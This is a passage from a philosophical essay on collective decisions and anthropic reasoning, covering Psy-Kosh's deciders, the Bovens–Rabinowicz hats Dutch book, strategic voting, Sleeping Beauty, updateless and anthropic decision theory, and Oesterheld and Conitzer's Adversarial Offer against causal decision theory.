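A decider can avoid the mistake by evaluating each policy as it looked before the coin landed. Updateless decision theory generalises this approach. Armstrong (2011) presents a related theory, anthropic decision theory, which is based on agents' beliefs about how their decisions are linked.

Alternatively, she can keep her credence of 0.9 and divide each outcome by the number of deciders who bring it about. Yea is then worth

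0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110,

and nay is worth

0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

These are a fifth of the original values of $550 and $700. A decider's credence in each result of the toss is its original probability multiplied by the number of deciders and divided by 5. Dividing the outcomes by the number of deciders cancels that multiplication and leaves only the division by 5, so the policies keep their original ranking. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, the same correction gives a yes a value of 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, which is a tenth of the original −$20.

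The participant who suggested this calculation justified it by changing the rules so that each decider receives an equal share of the money to pass on to the charity. If each share depended only on that decider's answer, the game would be additive in Conitzer's sense, and a decider who followed causal decision theory (CDT) would choose correctly using a credence of 0.9. The division is harder to justify under the original rules, because if the other eight deciders are going to say yea, the ninth decides what happens to all $1,000 rather than a ninth of it.

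Other participants object that yea is worth $910 only if the other deciders all say yea. Under CDT, a decider treats their answers as fixed. If she expects them to keep to the plan and say nay, saying yea would get the charity $100 on heads and nothing on tails. That is worth $10 to her, compared with $700 for nay, so she has no reason to break the agreement. If she were certain that the others would say yea, yea would be worth $910 and nay only $70. If she thinks each of the others will independently say yea with probability p, yea is worth 10 + 900p⁸ dollars and nay is worth 70 + 630(1 − p)⁸ dollars, so yea is better only if p is above about 0.71.

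A comment on Ape in the coat's post gives a similar argument for the green rooms. Suppose everyone intends to say no, but each person has a 1 per cent chance of saying yes. Your yes has an effect only if everyone else in a green room also says yes. That requires one other person if there are two green rooms, but 17 if there are 18. So if your yes has an effect, there are almost certainly two green rooms, and saying yes costs $52.

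A decider who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) lacks this protection. If she expects the others to answer as she does, she compares $910 with $700 and says yea. Beauty could avoid this problem by being a halfer, but a decider can't keep her credence at 1/2 on any plausible view of belief. Like Beauty in Conitzer's white room, the decider ignores what her policy would lose in cases her evidence has ruled out.

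Ape in the coat concludes that someone in a green room needs two probabilities, 90 per cent for betting $10 of her own on heads and 50 per cent for the group's decision, because "I" might have seen red whereas a "Decider" by definition always sees green. As an action-guiding probability, 50 per cent is right. In Psy-Kosh's version, if the payment for a nay were changed, the group should say yea whenever it was less than $550, and 1/2 is the only probability of tails that always gives this answer. But a decider doesn't need a second credence about the coin. She knows she is a decider, and her credence given that is 0.9. She uses 1/2 to evaluate a policy that other people will also carry out.

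### The Puzzle of the Hats

In Psy-Kosh's problem, individuals are usually right but the group does badly. The reverse can also happen. In a puzzle that Todd Ebert published in 1998, three players each wear a hat whose colour, black or white, depends on the toss of a fair coin. Each can see the other two hats but not her own. Each may guess her own colour or pass, and they share a prize if at least one of them guesses and nobody guesses wrong. Any guess has an even chance of being right, yet the players can win three times out of four if anyone who sees two hats of the same colour guesses the opposite colour and anyone else passes. In six of the eight possible arrangements, one player guesses and is right. In the other two, the hats are all the same colour and all three players guess wrong.

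Bovens and Rabinowicz adapted this puzzle to look for a Dutch book against a group whose members start with the same beliefs, share the same goal and trust each other's reasoning. The players now bet from a common fund. In the dark, each has a credence of 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour, so they should be willing to pay a bookmaker $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the colours differ. Then the lights come on. At least one player must see two matching hats, and for her everything depends on her own hat, so her credence that the colours differ is now 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy a single ticket of the same kind for $2, choosing at random if several players volunteer to sell. That price matches her credence, so it seems she should volunteer. If she does, the group's results are:

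| | Colours differ | All the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket bought in the dark | +$1 | −$3 |
| Ticket sold in the light | −$2 | +$2 |
| Net | −$1 | −$1 |

The group loses $1 for certain, although none of its members has misjudged the evidence.

Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the players should not sell the second ticket. Suppose Alice sees two matching hats, and each of the other players volunteers with probability p whenever she sees a matching pair. If Alice volunteers, the bookmaker will certainly get his ticket, and the group is as likely to gain $2 as to lose $2, so volunteering is worth nothing on average.

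If Alice stays back, what happens depends on the hats. If the colours differ, the other two each see one black hat and one white hat, so they know that selling would lose money. Nobody sells, and the group avoids the loss. If all the hats are the same colour, the others also see matching pairs, and at least one of them volunteers with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Staying back is therefore worth

½ × $2 × [1 − (1 − p)²] = p(2 − p) dollars.

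This is more than zero whenever p is above zero, so Alice does better to stay back if there is any chance that the others will volunteer. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies that no player can improve on by changing only her own, so there is no equilibrium in which all three volunteer with the same positive probability. If p is zero, volunteering and staying back are both worth nothing, so Alice has no reason to change. The only symmetric equilibrium is therefore for everyone to stay back, and the bookmaker then has no Dutch book.

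That proof assumes that players who see two different colours never volunteer. In their later paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz drop this assumption and find another symmetric equilibrium, in which all three players volunteer whatever they see. Nobody can prevent the sale by staying back, since the other two will volunteer anyway. But this equilibrium breaks down if there is a small chance that both of the others will mistakenly fail to volunteer. A player who knows that the colours differ should then stay back, because she has nothing to gain from selling and might cause a loss.

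If a married couple share their money but disagree about a claim, a bookmaker could exploit them by selling a ticket to one and buying it back from the other for less. Each spouse is the only person who would accept that side of the bet, so neither can leave it to someone else. But they may disagree because one is too optimistic or because they started from different assumptions. The hats case seemed more troubling because the players have made no such errors.

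The players also know in the dark that one of them will soon have a credence of 1/2 and more evidence than any of them has now. Bovens and Rabinowicz argue that this doesn't give them a reason to lower their own credence from 3/4 straight away, because one should defer to another person's future credence only if she will have all the evidence that anyone else in the group has. The player who sees two matching hats won't have all of it, because she can't see the colour of her own hat and the others can.

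### When her offer makes a difference

Bovens and Rabinowicz explain the result by supposing that everyone does bet on her credence. If the colours differ, Alice is then the only volunteer and is sure to sell the ticket. If they are all the same, there are three volunteers, and she has a 1/3 chance of selling it. Given that she sells the ticket, her credence that the colours differ should be

(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = 3/4,

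so she should want at least $3 for it. If the players all bet on their credences, then, each of them has a reason not to. The bet on snow in which a friend's car may not start has the same structure, except that here the link between the event and the bet exists only if the players volunteer. Once they all decide to stay back, anyone who did volunteer would be certain to sell.

The figure of 3/4 gives the right price for a policy that all three players follow. If everyone who sees a matching pair volunteers, the group always sells a ticket and has to pay out three times in four. Alice should use a different probability for her own choice, because the players share their money and it doesn't matter whose ticket the bookmaker buys. Her offer makes a difference only if he wouldn't have got a ticket without her. If the others are sure to volunteer when they see matching pairs, that happens only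 when the colours differ, so she should stay back at any price below $4.

At a price of $2, the puzzle is only weak evidence that betting prices and credences can differ, because a player who expects the others to stay back is indifferent about selling, as someone with a credence of 1/2 should be. The difference is clearer if the bookmaker raises his offer to two-thirds of the prize, about $2.67. He would still make a sure profit of 33 cents if he could always buy the second ticket. But Alice should now volunteer if everyone else stays back, since she could gain $2.67 or lose $1.33 with equal probability, and she should still stay back if everyone else volunteers.

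In the symmetric equilibrium, each player therefore volunteers at random, with probability p. Volunteering is worth $0.67 to Alice, and staying back is worth half of $2.67, multiplied by the chance that someone else volunteers when the hats match. The two are equal when 1 − (1 − p)² = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29. The bookmaker might not get his second ticket, so he has no sure profit.

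This equilibrium also shows which probability guides Alice's choice. Her offer makes a difference for certain if the colours differ, and with probability (1 − p)² = 1/2 if they are all the same. Given that it makes a difference, the probability that the colours differ is

½ / (½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3,

which is exactly the bookmaker's price. If someone asks her whether the colours differ, she should say that the probability is 1/2, but she should sell as if it were 2/3.

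The players can do better by agreeing beforehand that only one of them will sell. Judged before the lights come on, the three policies have these average results at the higher price:

| Who volunteers on seeing two matching hats | Average result of the second bet |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −$0.33 |
| Each player, with probability 0.29 | +$0.14 |
| Only Alice | +$0.33 |

### Voting against one's evidence

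Voters with a common aim should also consider when their votes would change the outcome. In an example from Bovens and Rabinowicz, the members of an expedition search separately for okapis, which are hard to find but easy to recognise. They then vote without consulting each other. If a majority says there are okapis in the area, the government will pay for a study, which is valuable if there are okapis and equally harmful if there are none.

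Suppose there are three members, and that okapis are as likely as not to live there. If they do, each member has a 40 per cent chance of seeing one. If they don't, each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking something else for one. A member who sees nothing should have a credence of

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.95) ≈ 0.39

that there are okapis. However, her vote matters only if the other two disagree. If they vote according to what they saw, one of them saw an okapi and the other didn't. The probability of this is 0.48 if there are okapis and 0.095 if there are none. Given such a split, the probability that there are okapis is about 0.76, so she should vote yes.

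If everyone reasoned like this, they would all vote yes even if nobody had seen anything, and they would be right only half the time. If they all vote according to what they saw, they are right 67 per cent of the time. The best rule that all three can follow without consulting each other is for anyone who sees nothing to vote yes with a probability of about 0.15. They are then right 69 per cent of the time.

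Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer studied such problems in elections and juries in the 1990s. If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. She may think that their votes outweigh her own doubts, and vote guilty too. If several jurors with doubts do this, the unanimity rule can lead juries to convict innocent people more often than a majority rule would. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also showed that a voter who knows little about the issues may do best to abstain, because her vote might overturn the decision of people who know more. Alice is in a similar position if the colours differ, since the other two players know that they do.

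A different voting rule can make honest votes the best votes. If one yes vote is enough to fund the study, the three explorers are right 82 per cent of the time when they vote according to what they saw. An explorer who saw nothing has no reason to vote yes, because her vote changes the result only if the others saw nothing either. Bovens and Rabinowicz likewise recommend a lower threshold for okapis, since seeing one is much stronger evidence than not seeing one.

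### Do the players need to hide what they think?

Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude more broadly that a group often needs "not simple truthfulness, but rather the right degree of truthfulness" in public statements. For example, they say that how loudly someone should warn about global warming depends on how warnings lead to collective action, as well as on her evidence of the danger.

This conclusion is convincing for votes and bets, but much less so for reports. An explorer who votes yes after seeing nothing is trying to bring about the best verdict, and if her colleagues understand the vote that way, she hasn't deceived anyone. But if she says she saw an okapi, she gives them false evidence, which they may use for other decisions. Someone who exaggerates a danger so that people will act also makes it harder for them to learn how serious it is, and once they expect exaggeration, they will discount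 what she says.

The players have difficulty in these examples because they must choose without hearing what the others know. When the lights come on, the players' credences that the colours differ are 1/2, 1 and 1 if they do, and 1/2 each if they don't. If they state these numbers honestly before anyone bets, a single report of 1 shows that the colours differ, while three reports of 1/2 show that all the hats are the same. They can then sell the second ticket only when the bookmaker will lose. At his higher price, this earns them $0.67 on average, twice as much as letting only Alice sell.

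Psy-Kosh's deciders would benefit in the same way. If they could count how many of them had a credence of 0.9, they would know how the coin had landed and could say yea on tails and nay on heads, raising an average of $850 instead of $700. If the three explorers compared their observations before voting, they would be right 82 per cent of the time under any voting rule.

Bovens and Rabinowicz recognise that what members should report depends on whether they can communicate beforehand. In the hats case, though, the communication they discuss is an agreement about who will sell, not an exchange of credences. Voters in a secret ballot or people who have to act quickly may not be able to do either. Exchanging credences is not always enough, either. Two explorers who are each 80 per cent confident that there are okapis may have made separate sightings or seen the same animal, and they need to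 compare what they saw before they can work out how confident to be together.

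## Can an agent decide without probabilities about who or when it is?

A decider in Psy-Kosh's problem chooses well if she judges each policy as it looked before the coin landed. On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can likewise work out the best policy for her wakings, then follow it when she wakes without asking what day it is. If this always works, she has no practical need for a credence about the day, and halfers and thirders have no disagreement about how she should act.

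Armstrong (2017) turns this idea into a general method in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. The method is for anthropic problems, in which an agent has to allow for the fact that she exists, or is awake, to observe anything. It uses only what halfers and thirders already agree on: the probability of heads for someone outside the experiment, what Beauty values, and the fact that she decides the same way at every waking.

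### The price of a coupon

Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about the total she makes over all her wakings, a plan to buy is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. But she might think of her wakings as separate people, since they don't remember each other, and care about how well they do on average. The plan is then worth

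½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x,

and she should pay no more than 50p. She bets like a thirder in one case and like a halfer in the other, but both times she has used a probability of 1/2 for the coin and none for the day. In terms of the stake-weighting formula, a pound on tails counts twice as much as a pound on heads if she adds up her winnings, and the same if she averages them.

Armstrong needs three principles to get from Sunday's calculation to a decision on waking. One is that an agent can commit herself to a later choice, unless by then she will have forgotten the commitment or will want something different. Another is that two problems with the same agents, choices, probabilities and payoffs call for the same decision, whatever their histories. This principle covers a variant in which nobody exists on Sunday, and a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two people in identical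 rooms if it lands tails. These people have no earlier self to plan for them, but they should choose as if they had. In support, Armstrong imagines that another drug makes Beauty forget her past before Monday but leaves her preferences and general knowledge intact. She would not pay to get those memories back before deciding about the coupon.

The last principle is that agents should make the same decisions in any two problems with the same possible linked decisions and the same payoffs for each agent. A causal decision theorist can object that this already requires Beauty to treat her choices as linked. Armstrong accepts that it seems to, but he needs this principle only for selfish agents.

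### Selfish agents

Suppose the machine in the variant creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical person called Snow White, with equal probability, on heads, and creates both on tails. The table shows what buying the coupon is worth to Beauty in each case.

| What Beauty cares about | Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
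|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Everyone's average | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Herself, as this particular body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Herself, as whoever has her psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

A selfish Beauty may identify with her body or with her psychology. Either way, she ignores Snow White's winnings if the coin landed tails. In a world where it landed heads and only Snow White exists, a Beauty who identifies with her body has no stake, while one who identifies with her psychology cares about Snow White as she would about herself. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept.

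The price for someone who cares about the average also depends on who else she counts in that average. Counting one bystander raises it from 1/2 to 4/7. Counting a large population raises it to almost 2/3, because two winners then raise the average by nearly twice as much as one.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Nick Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to discredit the self-indication assumption, which generalises the thirder's reasoning by favouring worlds with more observers in one's own situation. In it, physicists have two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. As they prepare to test the theories, a philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

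Armstrong asks how the philosopher should bet. Suppose there is one philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If he wants to maximise everyone's total winnings, he should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because if he is right, a trillion trillion philosophers win. If he is selfish, he counts only his own winnings and should accept only even odds. In both cases, he gives each theory a probability of 1/2. Armstrong thinks this removes the paradox, because extreme odds no longer seem strange when so many people gain.

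However, the result for the selfish philosopher holds only if he identifies with his psychology. If he identifies with his body, he has no stake in a small universe where the one philosopher is somebody else. Assuming the lone philosopher was equally likely to be any of the trillion trillion, he should accept the same extreme odds as the altruist, but he can't justify them by the number of philosophers who would win.

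Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument similarly. The argument says we would be more likely to find ourselves this early in human history if few people were still to come, so humanity will probably die out soon. Suppose an agent who cares about average welfare thinks there will have been 2,000 billion people if humanity survives the century and 200 billion if it doesn't, and gives each a probability of 1/2. She can choose between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. A pound adds ten times as much to the average in the smaller population, so the coin ticket is worth 5.5 times as much to her as the survival ticket. Preferring the coin ticket makes her seem to fear extinction, but she still gives it a probability of only 1/2.

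### Updateless decision theory

Anthropic decision theory is a version of updateless decision theory, which the computer engineer Wei Dai first described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai takes the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, whose input is everything the AI remembers and perceives and whose output is a decision. The AI has fixed weights on possible worlds, some of which contain the algorithm. It works out how each world would go for each output it might give to this input, and chooses the output with the best weighted result. If the algorithm never receives this input in some world, and nothing there depends on its answer, that world adds the same amount to every option and doesn't affect the choice.

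The theory departs from ordinary updating when the agent's choice matters in a world it has already ruled out. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the prediction is always right, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

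An updateless agent therefore pays, although it knows by then that the coin landed heads and that it will get nothing back.

In most situations an updateless agent acts as if it had updated. In Dai's example, someone draws balls from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The agent predicts the colour of each ball, and a proper scoring rule measures its predictions. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after one red ball the agent says 4/9, just as a forecaster who conditioned on the draw would.

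Dai claims that updateless decision theory turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. Suppose the physicists' experiment would cost a dollar, and skipping it would lead to a fatal accident if the smaller universe is real. If physicists face this choice a trillion times as often in the larger universe, an agent following the theory asks whether saving a trillion people a dollar each is worth one death, not how likely the larger universe is given the agent's own existence. People could use firm moral views to decide how to reason about their place in the world, or revise their morality to fit firm views about evidence. Dai reports having wavered between the two.

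### Probability as a degree of caring

If an agent never updates its weights, it is less obvious that they measure belief. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four things the weights might measure: how likely each world is to be the only real one, how likely the agent is to be in each world if all are real, how real each world is, or how much the agent cares about each world. On the first three readings, there should be a right set of weights before any evidence comes in, but Dai cannot see what would make one set right. He leans towards the fourth, because people may care about whatever they like.

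One reader objected that he could then choose to care only about worlds where everything went his way. Dai replied that people do not choose their values this way. He argued that the reader would hardly spend all his money on lottery tickets if someone proved to him that every possible world was real, so perhaps he already cares more about simple, orderly worlds.

This is a good answer to the objection that anyone could pick weights at will. It is less satisfying for a man who really does care most about worlds where he wins the lottery. On Dai's reading, he has unusual values but isn't mistaken about his chances, whereas most people would say he is wrong about the lottery. Armstrong's theory doesn't require this reading, since it can treat the probability of a fair coin in the ordinary way and apply values only to the people in each world.

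### Updating anyway

By contrast, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and also updates on her place in the world. If she is a thirder, she pays only 1/5 for a bet on heads and is vulnerable to Briggs's Dutch book.

DiGiovanni's reply to the Dutch book depends on whether Beauty can bind herself on Sunday. If she can, she will commit to refusing the waking bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't, she has to decide when she wakes, and by then she has reason to think tails more likely. She no longer occupies Sunday's point of view, so he sees no reason for her to choose as if she did. Someone who thinks choices should always fit the best original plan will disagree, but that principle is about action and needs its own defence.

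DiGiovanni's main argument is that credences should be based on evidence. If good betting results determined what Beauty should believe, her credence in heads would have to depend on whether she followed EDT or causal decision theory (CDT), and on whether she cared about her other wakings. Someone who changed her mind about Newcomb's problem would then have to change her credence in heads. He also asks whether an agent who made only one decision in her life, and so could never face a Dutch book, would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another. *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni 2026) objects more generally to using verdicts about actions to justify principles.

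Refusing to update can also lead to bad bets. In one of DiGiovanni's cases, ten people are in separate cubicles. On heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them at random, and on tails he puts one on all ten. Everyone in a red jacket may then take a bet that wins, say, $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who thinks her jacket tells her nothing, because somebody was bound to be wearing one, keeps a credence of 1/2 in heads. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts. But before the toss, a plan to accept was worth

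½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25

to each person. Someone who updates on the jacket has a credence of 1/11 in heads, and declines.

Joe Carlsmith, who has defended the self-indication assumption at length, also wants to keep bets and beliefs separate. DiGiovanni quotes his surprise at people who adjust their beliefs to get the right bets "instead of just, you know, betting that way". A halfer who follows EDT can demand better odds on heads because she will lose twice if the coin lands tails, and still expect to see heads as often as with any other coin. Carlsmith compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If an agent wants to take only one box although she can see that both are full, she should just take it, without persuading herself that the boxes are opaque.

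He also doubts that an agent can always find a point of view from which to plan. Beauty has one on Sunday, when she knows who and when she is. A cosmologist wondering how many observers exist has never had such a point of view, and her prior over universes may already contain assumptions about her place in them.

The most awkward case for DiGiovanni comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. You have a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical claim, and a calculator that is right 99 per cent of the time displays the answer "true". Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the claim is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. With a credence of 0.99 you should refuse. But suppose the universe contains N copies of you facing the same choice, and you care about the total they win. If the claim is true, 99 per cent of them see "true" and bet with you, and if it is false, only 1 per cent do. An agent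 who updates and follows EDT values the bet at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

and accepts. Judged beforehand, the policy loses about $4.50 for each of the N copies.

Christiano thinks EDT agents go wrong by updating before they calculate expected utility, because the calculator's answer then counts twice. DiGiovanni sees nothing wrong with counting both how likely the claim is and how many copies one's choice affects. He is right that 0.99 is the correct credence, since it would be absurd to read the display and be no more confident than before. But that credence doesn't make the bet good. If the agent divides each outcome's value by the number of copies who bring it about, as Psy-Kosh's deciders could, she gets 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so she declines the bet and keeps her credence.

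A commenter on DiGiovanni's post describes a stranger case, in which an agent who wants to give money to charity can donate $10 now or spend it on a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning $100. She can also plan to create 1,000 copies of herself if she wins, all of whom will think they have yet to choose. Under this plan, most agents in her position exist in worlds where the ticket won, so by the self-indication assumption she gives winning a probability of 0.91 and expects to donate $91. DiGiovanni finds such behaviour counterintuitive but no worse than other results that followers of EDT accept. That verdict seems too generous, because the agent can raise her credence in winning as high as she likes by planning to make more copies.

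### Are self-locating credences only goals?

Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no rational standard applies to some credences. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's place. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has superficially self-locating uncertainty. They wake at exactly one time in each possible world, so they are asking which world is actual, and they can use facts about sleep to estimate the time. Uncertainty is purely self-locating when all the candidates are in the same world. For example, if Dr Evil learns that someone has made an exact duplicate of him, he can know every physical fact and still wonder which of the two he is.

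Suppose someone makes five copies of a woman and assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. They sleep for a year, and each receives food in proportion to her number. When they wake, before they can notice their size, each bets on her number. They reason alike, so they all choose the same number. If they want as many winners as possible, they should choose 1. But if they care about each copy in proportion to her mass, and the heaviest weighs more than the two lightest together, they should choose 10.

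In general, if the copies give weight cᵢ to the winnings of copy i, they should bet as if the probability of being that copy were cᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. Their goals fully determine this number, whereas a gambler who has decided to maximise her winnings still has to find out whether a coin is biased. Adlam concludes that practical rationality doesn't determine how anyone should set a purely self-locating credence. She argues separately that epistemic rationality doesn't require the principle of indifference, which would give each copy an equal probability.

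Adlam accepts that evidence can constrain credences about which world is actual. She mentions Sleeping Beauty, who is uncertain about both the world and the day, only in a footnote suggesting that the double halfer is right. But her view would undermine Elga's argument for 1/3. Suppose Beauty assigns a share s of her credence in tails to Monday, and her credence in heads would be 1/2 if she learned it was Monday. By the standard update, her credence in heads on waking must be s / (1 + s). Elga's indifference between the two days sets s to 1/2, which gives 1/3. If Beauty may choose any s, she can have any credence in heads from 0 to 1/2, so she could change her opinion of the coin just by caring more about Tuesday. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to defend indifference or, like the double halfer, give up the standard update.

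### Does it follow that no credence is correct?

Armstrong shows that Beauty can choose a price for the coupon without a credence about the day, but this doesn't rule out there being a correct one. A trader can price an option without any opinion about how likely the share is to rise, but a risk manager's estimate of that likelihood can still be right or wrong. Psy-Kosh's group can choose its policy using only the original 1/2, but a member who learns that she is a decider should still have a credence of 0.9 in tails.

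Armstrong has a further reason for calling probability the wrong tool. The usual grounds for assigning one do not pick out an answer here, since long-run frequencies depend on whether we count wakings or runs, and Dutch books depend on how much Beauty values her other wakings. This is a serious point against anyone who thinks credences need a practical basis. However, people also defend both answers by appeal to evidence. In *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), an outsider called Prince Probability walks in and finds Beauty awake. If he was equally likely to come on either day, his credence in heads should fall to

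(½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × 1) = 1/3

by ordinary updating, and Beauty's evidence seems much the same as his. A halfer can reply that he might have found her asleep, whereas she could never have observed that. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2 and rejects CDT for this problem, so its halfer need not accept bets at even odds. The two sides still disagree about what Beauty learns when she wakes, and her successful policy for buying coupons doesn't settle that.

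### What should such an agent say?

An agent that decides without self-locating credences may still have to answer questions about them. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, declines to give probabilities for anthropic questions and asks instead which bet the questioner has in mind. Suppose Beauty can choose at each waking between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a chocolate if a random number between 0 and 1 is below p. If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much to her as one, she is indifferent when p is 1/3. If repeating an identical experience adds nothing, she wants only to maximise her chance of at least one chocolate, and she is indifferent when

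½ = ½p + ½[1 − (1 − p)²],

which gives p ≈ 0.38. That number describes her feelings about chocolate as well as the coin, so it would be a poor answer to someone who only wants to know how the coin landed.

Under updateless decision theory, reporting a credence is an act that the agent chooses for its results. Beauty should therefore report a credence in heads of 1/3 if a proper scoring rule adds up her losses over all her wakings, and 1/2 if it averages them within each run. If nobody is scoring her, she can honestly say that the coin was fair and that she wakes once on heads and twice on tails. A visitor can use these facts to work out his own probability of heads, which might differ from hers. It should be 1/3 if he chose his day at random and 1/2 if he had always planned to come on Monday.

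This answer would be evasive from someone whose evidence does settle her credence, such as a decider in Psy-Kosh's problem. She should say 0.9.

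## What if the event depends on the agent's own choice or forecast?

Suppose a woman is offered a bet that she is not a gambler. Accepting it is evidence that she is a gambler and will lose. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes this evidence into account when valuing the bet and causal decision theory (CDT) does not, so the most she should pay for the bet depends on which theory she follows. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use this difference to design an offer on which anyone who follows CDT loses money on average.

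In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she thought he would not take. Both think she has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

If he takes a box, she probably foresaw it and left that box empty. The chance that it holds money is 0.25, so buying it has an expected value of 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he therefore buys nothing.

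Under CDT, he estimates how likely each box is to already contain money, without treating his choice as evidence. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his credences that she predicted he would take nothing, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted he would take it, so his credence that it contains money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one must be ½ or more. His expected gain from buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

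Each box costs $1 and pays $3 if it holds money, so the agent should buy a box if the probability that it holds money is above 1/3. He may have a credence of 1/2 that box 1 holds money and a credence of 1/4 that it does given that he takes it. These are consistent, and he could honestly report both, but only the first is above 1/3. Once he has paid for box 1, he knows he took it, so his credence that it holds money drops to 1/4 and he values the box at 75 cents.

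*Dutch-Booking CDT* describes a general way to exploit this change. A bookmaker lets the agent bet on the outcome as part of his choice, then offers another bet before he learns anything else. For example, the seller could offer to buy back the box for 80 cents. The buyer would accept and lose 20 cents for certain. But if he knew this offer was coming, he might not buy the box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid this problem by putting the extra offer first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday, buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. He can't commit to anything else, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

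### Can a causal decision theorist avoid the loss?

The seller's scheme would still work if she predicted the buyer only slightly better than chance, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy assumed so far, which a defender of CDT might doubt is possible. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. He will value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the one he buys will contain about 95 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per cent more often than it had lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, anyone with its source code could predict it perfectly.

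The buyer could also choose a box by tossing a coin, and would gain 50 cents on average if the seller couldn't predict the result. However, CDT never requires him to toss it, because by its standard taking whichever box he thinks more likely to be full is at least as good. The seller could discourage him from tossing a coin by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it.

Another defence is that an agent's point of view can reasonably change over time, as a causal decision theorist's does in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has studied her. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because on Monday, but not on Tuesday, he treats Tuesday's choice as something to predict.

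The usual argument for CDT is also weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. Taking both of Newcomb's boxes gains an extra $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Buying one of the seller's boxes is better than buying nothing only if that box is full, and the buyer expects whichever box he takes to be empty.

Some philosophers add a condition to CDT that a choice must still look best once the agent knows he will make it. None of the buyer's options meets this condition. If he knows he will take one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will take neither, both are probably full, so taking one looks better. He could instead follow the plan he would have chosen on Monday, which would save him the 20 cents but wouldn't help if there were only one offer.

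A more promising change is to let him use a range of probabilities. Suppose he thinks the chance that each box holds money could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and judges each option by its worst expected value. He then buys nothing, but he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If asked how likely box 1 is to hold money, he has to give a range.

One can also change what counts as a cause. *Avoiding Calvinist Decision Traps using Structural Causal Models* describes a similar trap for agents who think of causation as physical processes ordered in time. It proposes that they instead think of causes as constraints on the sources of variation in a system, which can change what causal decision theory recommends.

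### Should an agent predict her own choice?

The buyer's credence about the boxes depends on how likely he thinks he is to take each one. Suppose he is sure he will take one of them, and that if the seller is wrong, she predicted the other. If his credence that he will take box 1 is a, his credence that it holds money is

0.25a + 0.75(1 − a) = 0.75 − 0.5a.

If he is 90 per cent confident of taking box 1, his credence that box 1 holds money is 0.3 and his credence that box 2 does is 0.7, so he should prefer box 2. But as he becomes more confident of taking box 2, box 1 starts to look better. The boxes look equally good only when he thinks he is equally likely to take either.

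The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent should not have credences about her options while she is choosing between them. One reason is that her bets would not reveal them. Suppose a woman likes coffee better than tea and would pay up to 20p extra to have it. Someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 if she orders tea. She should pay up to 80p for the ticket and then order tea, however unlikely she had thought it was that she would do so. The most she should pay depends on how much she prefers coffee, not on how confident she was of ordering it. Levi also thought an agent could not regard a choice as open while predicting how she would make it.

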